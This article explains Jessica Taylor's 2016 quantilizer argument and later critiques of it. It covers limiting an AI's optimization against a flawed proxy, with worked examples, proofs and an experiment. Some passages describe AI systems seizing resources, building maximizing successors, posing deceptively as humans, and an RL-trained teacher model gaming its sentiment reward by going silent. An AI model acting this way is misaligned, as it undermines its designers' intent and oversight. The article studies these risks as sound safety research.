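# Jessica Taylor's "Another view of quantilizers": limiting optimization as a defense against Goodhart's law

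## Goodhart's law and the quantilizer of 2015

*Another view of quantilizers* is a short mathematical post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Taylor posted it on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 9 January 2016, with the subtitle "avoiding Goodhart's Law". It concerns an agent that must act on an imperfect estimate of what its designer wants. The estimate is accurate on average over a trusted range of actions but may be badly wrong about any one action. Taylor shows that if the errors fall where they do the most harm, the agent gets the best guaranteed result by choosing at random from the highest-scoring trusted actions, and that it should do nothing if that result is not above zero.

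An agent that chooses this way is a quantilizer, a design Taylor introduced in autumn 2015. The central proof in the 2016 post comes from that earlier work.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it. Taylor's example is a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips it makes usually goes along with how useful it is to its owner, but a factory that made an extremely high number would probably be quite bad for the owner, because it would take metal, money and labour away from other uses.

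Taylor writes f for the true objective, an unknown function that gives the real worth of each possible action x. The designer has only a proxy, g. In the factory, g might estimate an action's worth from the paperclip count, while f is how much the owner would value the action after seeing everything the factory had done.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why measures fail under optimization. It builds on a list in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a forum post by Scott Garrabrant with examples from basketball. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is only 6′3″. In the extremal type, very high scores occur only in circumstances unlike those in which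 people observed the correlation between proxy and goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Causal failures come from acting on a proxy that does not cause the goal, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. Adversarial failures involve another party with its own aims, such as an NBA hopeful who lies about height.

Taylor's post predates these labels, but it concerns the extremal type. Regressional error alone gives an agent no reason to hold back because, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though it is less good than it looks. With extremal error, pushing harder can make the outcome worse. Garrabrant's post illustrates this with a geometric model in which the proxy and the goal follow a correlated bell-curve distribution, but no point can exist outside a large circle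 around the average. Suppose we draw some points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points finds winners that are better on both measures. After enough draws, though, the circle's boundary determines the result instead of the correlation, and the winner lies close to the point where the circle reaches furthest in the proxy's direction, where the goal is only average.

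Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal failures to two sources. The first is a model that is too simple. For example, a straight line fits the data because the curve's higher-order terms are small in the region observed so far, and optimization then moves toward the region where they are large. The second is a change of regime, as when a gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Either failure may come with little or no warning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization.

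### Maximizers and quantilizers

In the standard theory of rational choice, an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). If g(x) is the expected utility of action x according to the designer's stated utility function, an expected utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest g(x), however odd that action may be. The abstract of Taylor's 2015 paper, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market, and which acts without regard for whether it causes a crash.

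A quantilizer needs one more ingredient, the base distribution γ. This is a trusted probability distribution over actions, and it might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. For a chosen fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1, a q-quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank all actions by g, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, and stop when the total reaches q.
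3. Discard everything below that point and draw one action at random from the rest, in the proportions that γ gives them.

The fraction q measures probability, not the number of actions, so the "top 10%" may contain three actions or three million. Because the kept probabilities add up to q, the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to one. An action x wholly above the cut therefore has probability p(x) = γ(x)/q. If the cut falls partway through an action's probability, only the part above the cut counts.

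Suppose γ describes the plans a human manager of the paperclip factory might choose, and g scores each plan by its estimated worth to the owner.

| Plan | Probability under γ | Score g | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melt down all the metal within reach | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| Build a second plant | 4% | 20 | 40% |
| Buy a faster machine | 15% | 12 | 50% |
| Add overtime | 30% | 10 | 0% |
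| Run a normal shift | 50% | 8 | 0% |

The top two plans take up 5 of the 10 percentage points. The other 5 come from the faster machine's 15, so the quantilizer never picks the two ordinary plans. The average score is 10.6 for the human manager, 24 for the quantilizer and 100 for a maximizer, which melts the metal every time.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that at q = 1 the agent samples from γ itself, which is pure imitation, and that as q approaches 0 it settles on the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under γ. In the factory example, it already does so at q = 0.01. Unlike an unrestricted maximizer, a quantilizer cannot choose an action with zero probability under γ at any q.

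### The 1/q bound

The safety argument rests on one property of this procedure. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under γ:

p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every action x.

Now let the cost c(x) = g(x) − f(x) be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, and suppose that it is never negative. The agent's expected cost is the sum of p(x)c(x) over all actions. Replacing each p(x) with the larger number γ(x)/q can only raise that sum, so

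expected cost under p ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most ten times that of sampling from γ, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. In the factory, suppose that melting down the metal is really worth nothing, so that its cost is 100, and that g is accurate for the other four plans. The human manager's expected cost is then 1% of 100, or 1. The 0.1-quantilizer's is 10% of 100, or 10, which is the limit. The maximizer's is 100.

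Demski and Garrabrant turn the bound into a rule for setting q. If g is off by at most k on average over γ, the quantilizer's expected overestimate is at most k/q, even in the worst case, where all of the error lies in the fraction it keeps. A designer who will tolerate an expected overestimate of r can set q = k/r. Demski and Garrabrant compare γ to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any particular apple, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible may be choosing only among bad ones.

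Many cautious rules would satisfy a bound of this kind. The case for the quantilizer is that, for a given cap on worst-case cost relative to γ, no other rule achieves a higher expected g. Taylor proved this in a forum post of 28 September 2015, *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*. The constraint in the title requires that, for every possible non-negative cost function, the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times that of γ. (The post's date comes from *Quantilization*, a LessWrong index page that lists the post and its 2016 sequel.)

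Taylor first shows that any agent that meets this constraint must also keep every p(x) at or below γ(x)/q. Suppose it exceeded that limit for one action, and let the cost be 1/γ(x) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost is then exactly 1 under γ but more than 1/q under the agent's distribution, which violates the constraint. The cap on cost and the cap on probability are therefore equivalent. To get the highest expected g under this cap, an agent should give the top-ranked action its full allowance of γ(x)/q, then the next, until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. In the factory example, the allowances under a tenfold cap are 10% for the metal and 40% for the second plant, and any other distribution within the cap has an average score below 24.

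The theorem also explains why the agent picks at random. Carey, restating Taylor's results, notes that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that γ gives none, its performance has no lower limit, because that action could do any amount of harm without changing the average harm over γ. When actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero, so any rule that picks a single best action has this problem, including rules that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour.

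In September 2015, Taylor took the cost c of an action to be how much worse it is than doing nothing, according to the designer's true utility function, or zero if it is better. The January 2016 post replaced this with the proxy's error, g − f. The proof still works because it only assumes that c is never negative, but treating the error as non-negative requires a separate argument.

### Satisficing and the 2015 paper

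MIRI announced a full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, in November 2015. RankDBLP, an index of computer science publications, lists it among the papers of the AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, which met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. The *Another view* post came out between the announcement and the workshop.

The announcement presents quantilization as a way to make "satisficing" precise. A satisficer looks for an action that is good enough, meaning one whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having built ten. Satisficing is attractive because such an agent has no need to use up the universe's resources making more paperclips.

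The weakness is that the threshold rules out only poor actions and treats everything above it as equally acceptable, including extreme plans. One very effective way to reach a threshold is to build a maximizer. MIRI's answer is that building a maximizer need not be a good way to quantilize. If such delegation has very low probability under γ, the quantilizer will seldom choose it. For example, if a human would hand the task to a maximizer one time in a million, the 1/q bound means that a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand. It may well do so that often, because a plan to build a maximizer would presumably rank near the top. The bound limits only how often this happens, and it depends on the one-in-a-million figure being accurate.

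The same reasoning applies to the other problems that motivated the paper. An AI system with the goal of reducing cancer rates might find that it could do so by causing more deaths from another terminal illness. A very capable system might find that seizing resources helps with almost any goal. g could rate both actions highly, but a human would almost never take them, so a quantilizer is unlikely to take them either. It can still outdo the human because it favors the actions that g rates highest among those the human might have taken. Taylor also proposed a "targeted-impact" version, in which the designer specifies a restricted domain where the quantilizer should have little impact and leaves it free to have more elsewhere.

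According to the announcement, quantilization "is not a magic bullet" and depends strongly on how the designer specifies γ. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly where the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a problem relevant to the satisficing argument: a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. If building other agents is ordinary behavior under γ, as it might be for an AI system that imitates software engineers, the cap gives little protection against a successor that maximizes. They also warn that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The September 2015 theorem takes q as given, but in the January 2016 version Taylor starts from the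 size of the proxy's average error and calculates q.

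## The 2016 argument step by step

### What the agent knows

In *Another view of quantilizers*, an agent has to choose an action x from a set X. It ought to maximize the true objective f, but it knows only the proxy g and a guarantee about how accurate g is:

E_γ[|g(x) − f(x)|] ≤ k

E_γ is the average over actions drawn from the base distribution γ. The vertical bars make every error positive, so if g is 100 too high for one action and 100 too low for another, the errors don't cancel out. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of zero.

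Taylor objects to the obvious policy of taking the action with the highest g, because that action may be rare under γ and the guarantee only weakly limits g's error on rare actions. The average weights each action's error by its probability, so g can overrate action x by as much as k/γ(x) without breaking the guarantee. If k is 2, g can overrate a one-in-a-million action by two million.

Taylor gives no numerical example, but four plans are enough to show the effect. Let k be 2.

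| Plan | Probability under γ | Score g | Largest possible overestimate, k/γ | Lowest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 40% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 9% | 10 | 22.2 | −12.2 |
| D | 1% | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The last two columns assume that all of the error falls on the plan in that row. A maximizer picks D, which scores 100 but could be worth as little as −100. The other plans also have negative worst cases, the mildest being −1 for B, so no single plan guarantees a value above zero. But an agent that picks a plan at random from γ has an average score of 4 and an average error of at most 2, so it is guaranteed an average value of at least 2.

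### The adversary's move

Taylor sets the problem up as a game. The agent commits to a distribution p over actions and to a probability a of acting at all. An adversary who knows a and p, but not which action the draw will produce, then picks the most harmful f that the guarantee allows. The agent chooses a and p to make the following quantity as large as possible:

the minimum of a·E_p[f], over every f with E_γ[|g − f|] ≤ k.

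The adversary is hypothetical and serves only to calculate the worst-case guarantee. Random choice helps because the adversary has to decide where to put the errors before the agent draws a plan, without knowing which one it will be.

The probability a multiplies the whole expression, so the agent should set it to 1 if the best guaranteed value of E_p[f] is positive and to 0 if that value is negative. If it is positive, acting only half the time would halve the guaranteed gain without making it any safer.

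Taylor then notes that the most harmful f never exceeds g. If f were higher than g for some action, the adversary could lower it to g there, which would free up some of the permitted error and leave the agent no better off. The cost c(x) = g(x) − f(x) is therefore never negative in the worst case, as the proof requires. Because only overestimates can hurt the agent, the guarantee also holds under a weaker premise, in which k limits just the average overestimate, E_γ[max(g − f, 0)].

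Once c replaces f, the agent's expected result is E_p[g] − E_p[c]. The adversary maximizes E_p[c] subject to E_γ[c] ≤ k. Taylor then refers the reader to the September 2015 proof, but that proof assumes a cap on cost relative to γ. The 2016 problem has only the error budget k, so the argument needs another step.

Raising c(x) by one unit uses up γ(x) of the adversary's budget and takes p(x) away from the agent. Each unit of budget spent on x therefore costs the agent p(x)/γ(x), which is the probability ratio. The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on an action where this ratio is highest. That action gets a cost of k/γ(x) and every other action gets zero. The total damage is k times the highest ratio, so

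guarantee for p = E_p[g] − k · max p(x)/γ(x).

Carey proves a slightly more general version of the result using the same adversary, which puts all the loss on one action. If p includes an action that γ never produces, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

### Why the answer is a quantilizer

An agent can raise its expected score by concentrating on high-scoring actions, but this also raises the highest ratio and therefore the penalty. To find the p that best balances score against penalty, take any p with a finite highest ratio and call that ratio 1/q. Both distributions add up to 1, so the highest ratio is at least 1 and q is at most 1.

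Replacing p with the q-quantilizer does not increase the penalty, because a q-quantilizer keeps every ratio at or below 1/q. It also does not lower the expected score, because by the 2015 theorem no other distribution under that cap has a higher expected g. So for any way of choosing, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good, and only the value of q remains to be chosen.

The same fact appears in the theory of financial risk. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. It equals the highest expected loss that an adversary can produce by reweighting the cases without giving any case more than 1/τ times its original weight (*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, 2026). With scores in place of losses and q in place of τ, this means that the quantilizer's average score is the highest that any distribution can reach under the cap.

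For the four plans, with k = 2, the guarantees are as follows.

| Rule | Expected score | Highest ratio | Penalty | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer (always D) | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer (C and D) | 19 | 10 | 20 | −1 |
| 0.5-quantilizer (B, C and D) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Imitation, q = 1 (all four) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The 0.5-quantilizer picks B 80% of the time, C 18% and D 2%. If all of the error falls on D, making it worth −100, the expected result is 3.2 + 1.8 − 2 = 3. If the error falls on B instead, B is worth −1 and the expected result is still −0.8 + 1.8 + 2 = 3. The error does the same damage whichever of the three plans the adversary puts it on, because the quantilizer doubles the probability of each plan it keeps.

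These are worst-case figures, and the ranking can reverse when the errors fall elsewhere. If g is exactly right, the maximizer gets 100 and the 0.5-quantilizer only 7. If g overrates every plan by 2, which also uses all the allowed error, they get 98 and 5. Taylor's argument does not show that a quantilizer does well on average or in a typical case, because that would require an assumption about how likely the different versions of f are, and the premises include none.

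### Finding the best q

Taylor concludes that the solution is a q-quantilizer "for some q". The post does not specify q, but a short calculation gives its value.

Suppose the agent wants to guarantee itself at least V. A q-quantilizer does this if its expected score minus k/q is at least V. Multiplying both sides by q turns the condition into

the sum of γ(x)(g(x) − V) over the actions it keeps ≥ k.

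An action that scores above V adds to this sum and one that scores below V subtracts from it. The sum is therefore largest when the agent keeps every action above V and drops every action below it, which makes the sum equal to E_γ[max(g − V, 0)]. This quantity shrinks as V rises. For any k above zero, the highest guarantee within reach is thus the V that solves

E_γ[max(g(x) − V, 0)] = k.

The best q is the total probability that γ gives to actions scoring above V. Including actions that score exactly V makes no difference. The quantilizer therefore keeps actions that score higher than V, the average score it can guarantee.

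In the example, the solution is V = 3. Plan A scores less than 3, so it contributes nothing. The other three plans contribute 0.40 × 1 + 0.09 × 7 + 0.01 × 97 = 0.40 + 0.63 + 0.97 = 2, as required. Their probabilities add up to 50%, so the best q is 0.5.

We can also prove, without the 2015 theorem, that no agent can guarantee more than the quantilizer. Suppose the adversary chooses an f that equals g for plans scoring up to V and equals V for plans scoring higher. In the example, the four plans would then be worth 1, 3, 3 and 3. The average error over γ is exactly 2, so the premises allow this f, and no plan is worth more than 3, which is what the quantilizer guarantees. An agent that chooses plans outside γ gains nothing, because it then has no guarantee at all.

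The equation for V is familiar from economics. In Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved, a searcher faces several closed boxes and must pay to open each one and see the prize inside. The searcher should open them in order of their "reservation values". *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) defines a box's reservation value σ as the solution of

cost of opening = E[max(prize − σ, 0)].

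This is the equation for V, with k as the cost of opening the box and g as the prize. A searcher who holds a prize worth V would just break even by paying k to open a box whose prize is the score of an action drawn from γ. Taylor's agent does not pay k, but the comparison lets us think of the average error as a fee for relying on the proxy.

### When to do nothing

The agent should act only if V is above zero. Putting V = 0 into the equation turns this into a simple test: acting beats doing nothing exactly when

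E_γ[max(g(x), 0)] > k.

The left-hand side is the average score over γ, with negative scores counted as zero. For the four plans, it is 4. If k were 4.5, the agent's best action would be to imitate γ, with a guarantee of 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the agent should do nothing.

Solving the equation for other values of k shows how the best policy changes as the proxy gets worse.

| Average error bound k | Best q | Plans kept | Guarantee |
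|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.9 | 0.01 | D | 100 − 100k |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.1 | C and D | 19 − 10k |
| 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 | B, C and D | 7 − 2k |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | All four | 4 − k |
| Above 4 | None | Do nothing | 0 |

In the first row, where k is below 0.9, the agent should choose D every time, as a maximizer would. D's score is so high that even the worst allowed error leaves it ahead of the alternatives. At k = 0.5, for example, g could overrate D by at most 50, so D is worth at least 50. How much caution the argument recommends depends on how k compares with the scores.

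Full maximization can be the best policy here only because D has a probability of 1%, which limits how large its hidden error can be. With a continuum of actions, each of probability zero, there is no such limit, and the penalty k/q grows without bound as q shrinks. If the average size of the scores over γ is finite, the penalty eventually exceeds the expected score for any k above zero, so the agent must either keep a fraction of γ larger than zero or do nothing.

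### What changed from 2015

In the September 2015 version, an action's cost was separate from its score g, and the agent never subtracted one from the other. The designer had to decide how large a multiple of γ's expected cost to allow, and had no basis in the theorem for choosing it.

In the 2016 argument, the cost is the proxy's error, which is in the same units as the score, so the agent can subtract it from the score. The agent then maximizes a single quantity, the guaranteed value of f, and k, g and γ determine q. The 2016 argument can also imply that the agent should do nothing, whereas the 2015 theorem only compares ways of acting. Taylor sums up this view as "conservatively optimizing given adversarial uncertainty" about the true utility function.

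The two formulations are almost equivalent. In both, the solution is a distribution whose expected score cannot be raised without also raising the worst-case cost. The 2015 formulation sets a fixed limit on that cost, while the 2016 one subtracts a penalty for each unit of it. Any solution to the 2016 problem also solves the 2015 problem if the limit is set to that solution's highest ratio.

The translation also works in reverse, so we can work out what a designer who simply picks a value of q is assuming about the proxy. In the example, a designer who chooses q = 0.1 is acting as if k were between 0.9 and 1.5, and one who chooses q = 0.5 is acting as if k were between 1.5 and 3. The word "almost" allows for ties. A value such as q = 0.3, where the cutoff falls partway through plan B, is best only if k is exactly 1.5, when every q from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same guarantee of 4.

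The 2016 rule also differs from Demski and Garrabrant's q = k/r, which does not depend on the scores. With k = 2, a designer who would tolerate an overestimate of r = 20 would set q = 0.1 and get a guarantee of −1. Maximizing the guarantee gives q = 0.5, which corresponds to r = 4.

All of this takes k as given. The designer no longer has to choose q but must know the proxy's average error over γ, and Taylor's argument gives no way to find it and no reason to expect it to be small. Checking a sample of actions may not reveal the error. If all of it lies in D, a hundred random draws from γ have about a 37% chance of missing D, and the proxy would then look perfect. The guarantee can also fail if the designer has the wrong value for k. Suppose the designer believes that k is 2 and builds the 0.5-quantilizer, but the average error is really 4.5 and all of it falls on D. The expected result is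 then 7 − 9 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

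## What the guarantee depends on

### Hidden gains and losses

Taylor's premise limits the average size of the proxy's error, whichever direction the error takes. Carey studies a weaker premise that lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. An action's hidden reward is f(x) − g(x), the part of its real worth that is missing from the proxy. The weaker premise requires only that the average hidden reward over γ be at least −k, so an action that is much better than its proxy score can make up for one that is much worse.

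The best way of choosing then depends on how large the hidden reward of a single action can be. If it can't exceed some limit m, a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, which is

expected g − k/q − (1/q − 1)m.

When m = 0, this is the guarantee from Taylor's argument. A positive m affects the choice of q in the same way as raising the error bound from k to k + m, so the agent should stay closer to imitating γ the more hidden good the actions might do.

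The result changes if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't. A quantilizer never takes the actions below its cut, so the adversary can hide an enormous gain in one of them. That gain offsets losses in the average over γ, which lets the adversary impose the largest allowed loss on every action the quantilizer might take. A maximizer risks the same loss but has a higher score, and an imitator loses at most k on average. Carey shows that no other rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating.

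If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Any other distribution makes some action more likely than it is under γ and another less likely. The adversary can put a huge loss on the more likely action and balance it with a huge gain on the less likely one.

For plans A to D, with k = 2, the guarantees are as follows.

| Hidden reward of each plan | Maximizer | 0.5-quantilizer | Imitation |
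|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | −100 | 3 | 2 |
| At most 5 | −595 | −2 | 2 |
| At least −50, no upper limit | 50 | −43 | 2 |
| At least −200, no upper limit | −100 | −193 | 2 |
| No limit either way | None | None | 2 |

In the third row, plan A, which the quantilizer drops, could actually be worth 47 instead of 1. That lets the adversary subtract 50 from the value of each of the other three plans.

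Taylor's premise rules this out, because a hidden gain counts toward k just as a hidden loss does. The guarantee also needs no separate limit on how bad any one action can be, because a limit on the average over γ is enough, although a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, wrote that the guarantee disappears without a limit on each action.

The stricter premise may be hard to satisfy, though. Taylor pointed out in September 2015 that most ordinary actions might turn out very good or very bad through "butterfly effects", long chains of unforeseen consequences. Suppose every plan has a hidden reward of +1,000 or −1,000, and these average to zero over γ. The average size of the error is still 1,000. For the four plans, Taylor's agent should do nothing once k exceeds 4.

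In a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey concludes that a fully general, autonomous task is best modeled with no limit in either direction, which leaves imitation as the only safe choice. For narrower tasks, Carey thinks the case for quantilizing is open and lists four conditions for it. It must be enough for the agent to perform slightly better than a human. Everything important must appear either in the stated utility function or in the human demonstrations. The agent must not make rare, unseen benefits less frequent, and the proxy scores must differ enough to make it worth departing from imitation.

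### Where the good actions lie

Even when the premises hold, a quantilizer may do badly because of how scores and costs are spread over the actions. Stuart Armstrong examined this in *Thoughts on Quantilizers* (June 2017), using the same f and g as *Another view of quantilizers*. He imagined a large mass of mediocre, harmless actions, a thinner tail of better ones that are still harmless, and a much thinner tail of actions with very high scores and very high costs.

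A quantilizer does well here if its cut falls in the middle group. If q is too large, it keeps mostly mediocre actions and the average result is mediocre too, while a q that is too small leaves only the harmful actions. For example, with the four plans, when k is 2 and all of the error falls on D, q = 0.5 gives a better result than q = 1 or q = 0.1.

In Armstrong's other case, there is no middle group, and every high-scoring action has a high cost. No value of q helps. Suppose B, C and D are really worth −1, −5 and −50. Imitation then yields −0.85 on average, and smaller values of q do worse. Armstrong concludes that the designer has chosen a terrible proxy. Under the 2016 rule, an agent that knew the average error in this example, 4.85, would do nothing. But a designer who believed that k was 2 would build the 0.5-quantilizer and get −2.7.

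Armstrong also considers a different design that picks among all actions scoring within some percentage of the highest score. It is less likely to include mediocre actions but more likely to keep only harmful ones. To make it safer, the designer could arrange for at least one harmless plan to score near the top. For an agent tasked with making a single paperclip, that might mean capping its utility at one paperclip and leaving tools for melting and stretching steel nearby, along with a few robot arms. If one safe plan exists, many similar ones probably do too. The designer still has to predict correctly that the plan is safe, which is easier for a paperclip than for a task that no human knows how to do.

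### Where γ comes from

The designer has to supply γ, which the discussion so far has taken as given. A completely random γ is of little use. If a coffee-making robot chose its motor commands at random, almost no sequence would make coffee, so q would have to be extremely small for the robot to make any. At such a small q, the cap on probability ratios hardly restricts anything.

A pseudonymous forum user turned this into a general objection in November 2021, arguing that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer with a short output. Suppose a strategy that takes n bits to write down makes up about one part in 2ⁿ of all strategies. The best n-bit strategy alone then takes up a share of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with roughly that q must do at least as well. Conversely, suppose a maximizer has a long numbered list of random strategies. About one in every 2ⁿ entries belongs to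 the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the maximizer can find one early in the list and needs only about n bits to give its number. Each agent can therefore match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits. The forum user considered quantilizers a failure on this basis, because MIRI researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not a satisfactory way to control it.

The argument assumes a γ that covers all possible strategies, including computer programs that the agent could write and run. If γ is human behavior, the same number of bits gives the agent much less power. Suppose people steer the coffee robot with a joystick. A 0.25-quantilizer over their behavior corresponds to a maximizer that can output only two bits, which are the random seed for an imitation of a human. It can choose among four things a person might have done, but it can't write a program. The equivalence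 therefore shows that nearly all of a quantilizer's safety has to come from γ, but it doesn't refute quantilizers.

Human behavior is not automatically safe either. The comments under *When to use quantilization* discuss a school that hires a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above a threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the performance is fake. But if all the teachers teach to the test as hard as they can, there is no reason to expect such a limit, and the school would be sampling from people who already exploit the proxy. Carey's premise rests on the idea that designers may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

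Getting γ from a predictor of human behavior is also difficult in practice. A very good predictor might assign nearly all its probability to one action, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. With a poor predictor, the spread of options reflects the learning algorithm more than the person. One proposed remedy is to vary the person's circumstances slightly, for example by listing the options in a different order, changing the room temperature or suggesting random words, and to collect the resulting actions. This can go wrong when the change matters to the decision, as temperature does when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

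### When γ is a learned model

Jermyn considers a language model as the source of γ. The designer prompts it to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, draws about 1/q answers and keeps the best one. Even a single draw carries some risk, since the model may describe someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the answers but makes mistakes more dangerous. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose helpful new technology happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. As q shrinks, the kept answer becomes less typical of the model and might come from a simulated deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

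A quantilizer adds about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand draws provide only about ten bits. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing a generative model makes it more powerful only to the extent that it makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter also thought an unsafe training distribution mattered more than the risk added by selection, and suggested training a second model on the selected answers to reduce the sampling needed.

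Prompting a language model is also a form of selection. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey describes language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. That probability is usually tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. If a human would write the prompt one time in a billion, the bound allows harmful outputs to be up to a billion times more likely than in human text as a whole.

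Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a more basic problem with learned models. A predictor learns to give a reasonable probability to whatever the human does, but it may also give some probability to things the human would never do. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an action that the person never takes. The model is still an excellent imitator by the usual measures, but a 0.01-quantilizer based on it may take the action 1% of the time. The ratio of that probability to the person's own is infinite.

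The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the human behaves, and any event that has never happened before.
2. Build a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that the human will pursue the proxy almost perfectly.
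3. The program for this second hypothesis is longer by only some number of bits Δ, enough to describe the proxy, the event, a search procedure and one further number. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. The data can't separate the two hypotheses, because the event has never happened. The imitator therefore goes on giving near-perfect optimization at least a 2^−Δ share of its predictions.

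However safe the real human is, an agent can reach that behavior without making anything more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. More training data hardly helps. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How much this threatens a quantilizer depends on its total allowance. A single choice with q = 0.01 allows a ratio of 100, which is less than seven bits. The description in step 3 would presumably need many more bits than that. A hundred such choices in a row could add up to over 660 bits.

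Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000.

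With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used very little more. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

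The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed close to the model while moving far from the human text the model was trained on. The experiment supports the idea that agents can exploit simple behaviors that a predictor fails to rule out, but it doesn't test whether near-perfect optimization is itself simple enough to exploit.

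Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action gets more probability than the human would give it. An agent that gives no action more than 1/q times the imitator's probability therefore gives none more than 1/q times the human's, which restores the original bound. The imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

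### Many decisions in a row

The 1/q cap applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at each of n steps, a sequence of actions can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under γ. With q = 0.1 and five steps, that limit is 100,000.

Taylor's September 2015 post illustrates this with two games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Under γ, every number is equally likely. A 0.125-quantilizer that plays each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs come up one time in 64 under γ, so if only these pairs cause harm, the agent causes 64 times as much expected harm as γ. An agent that quantilizes over pairs of numbers picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and it causes at most 8 times as much expected harm as γ.

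Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the bound, but it leaves little room for improvement at each step. An overall q of 0.1 spread evenly over five steps allows about as much selection as a q of 0.63 at each step.

Separate choices are safe if the total cost is a sum of costs that each depend on only one step. Each step's expected cost is then at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, so the same bound holds for the total. With q = 0.1, five steps would multiply the total expected cost by at most 10.

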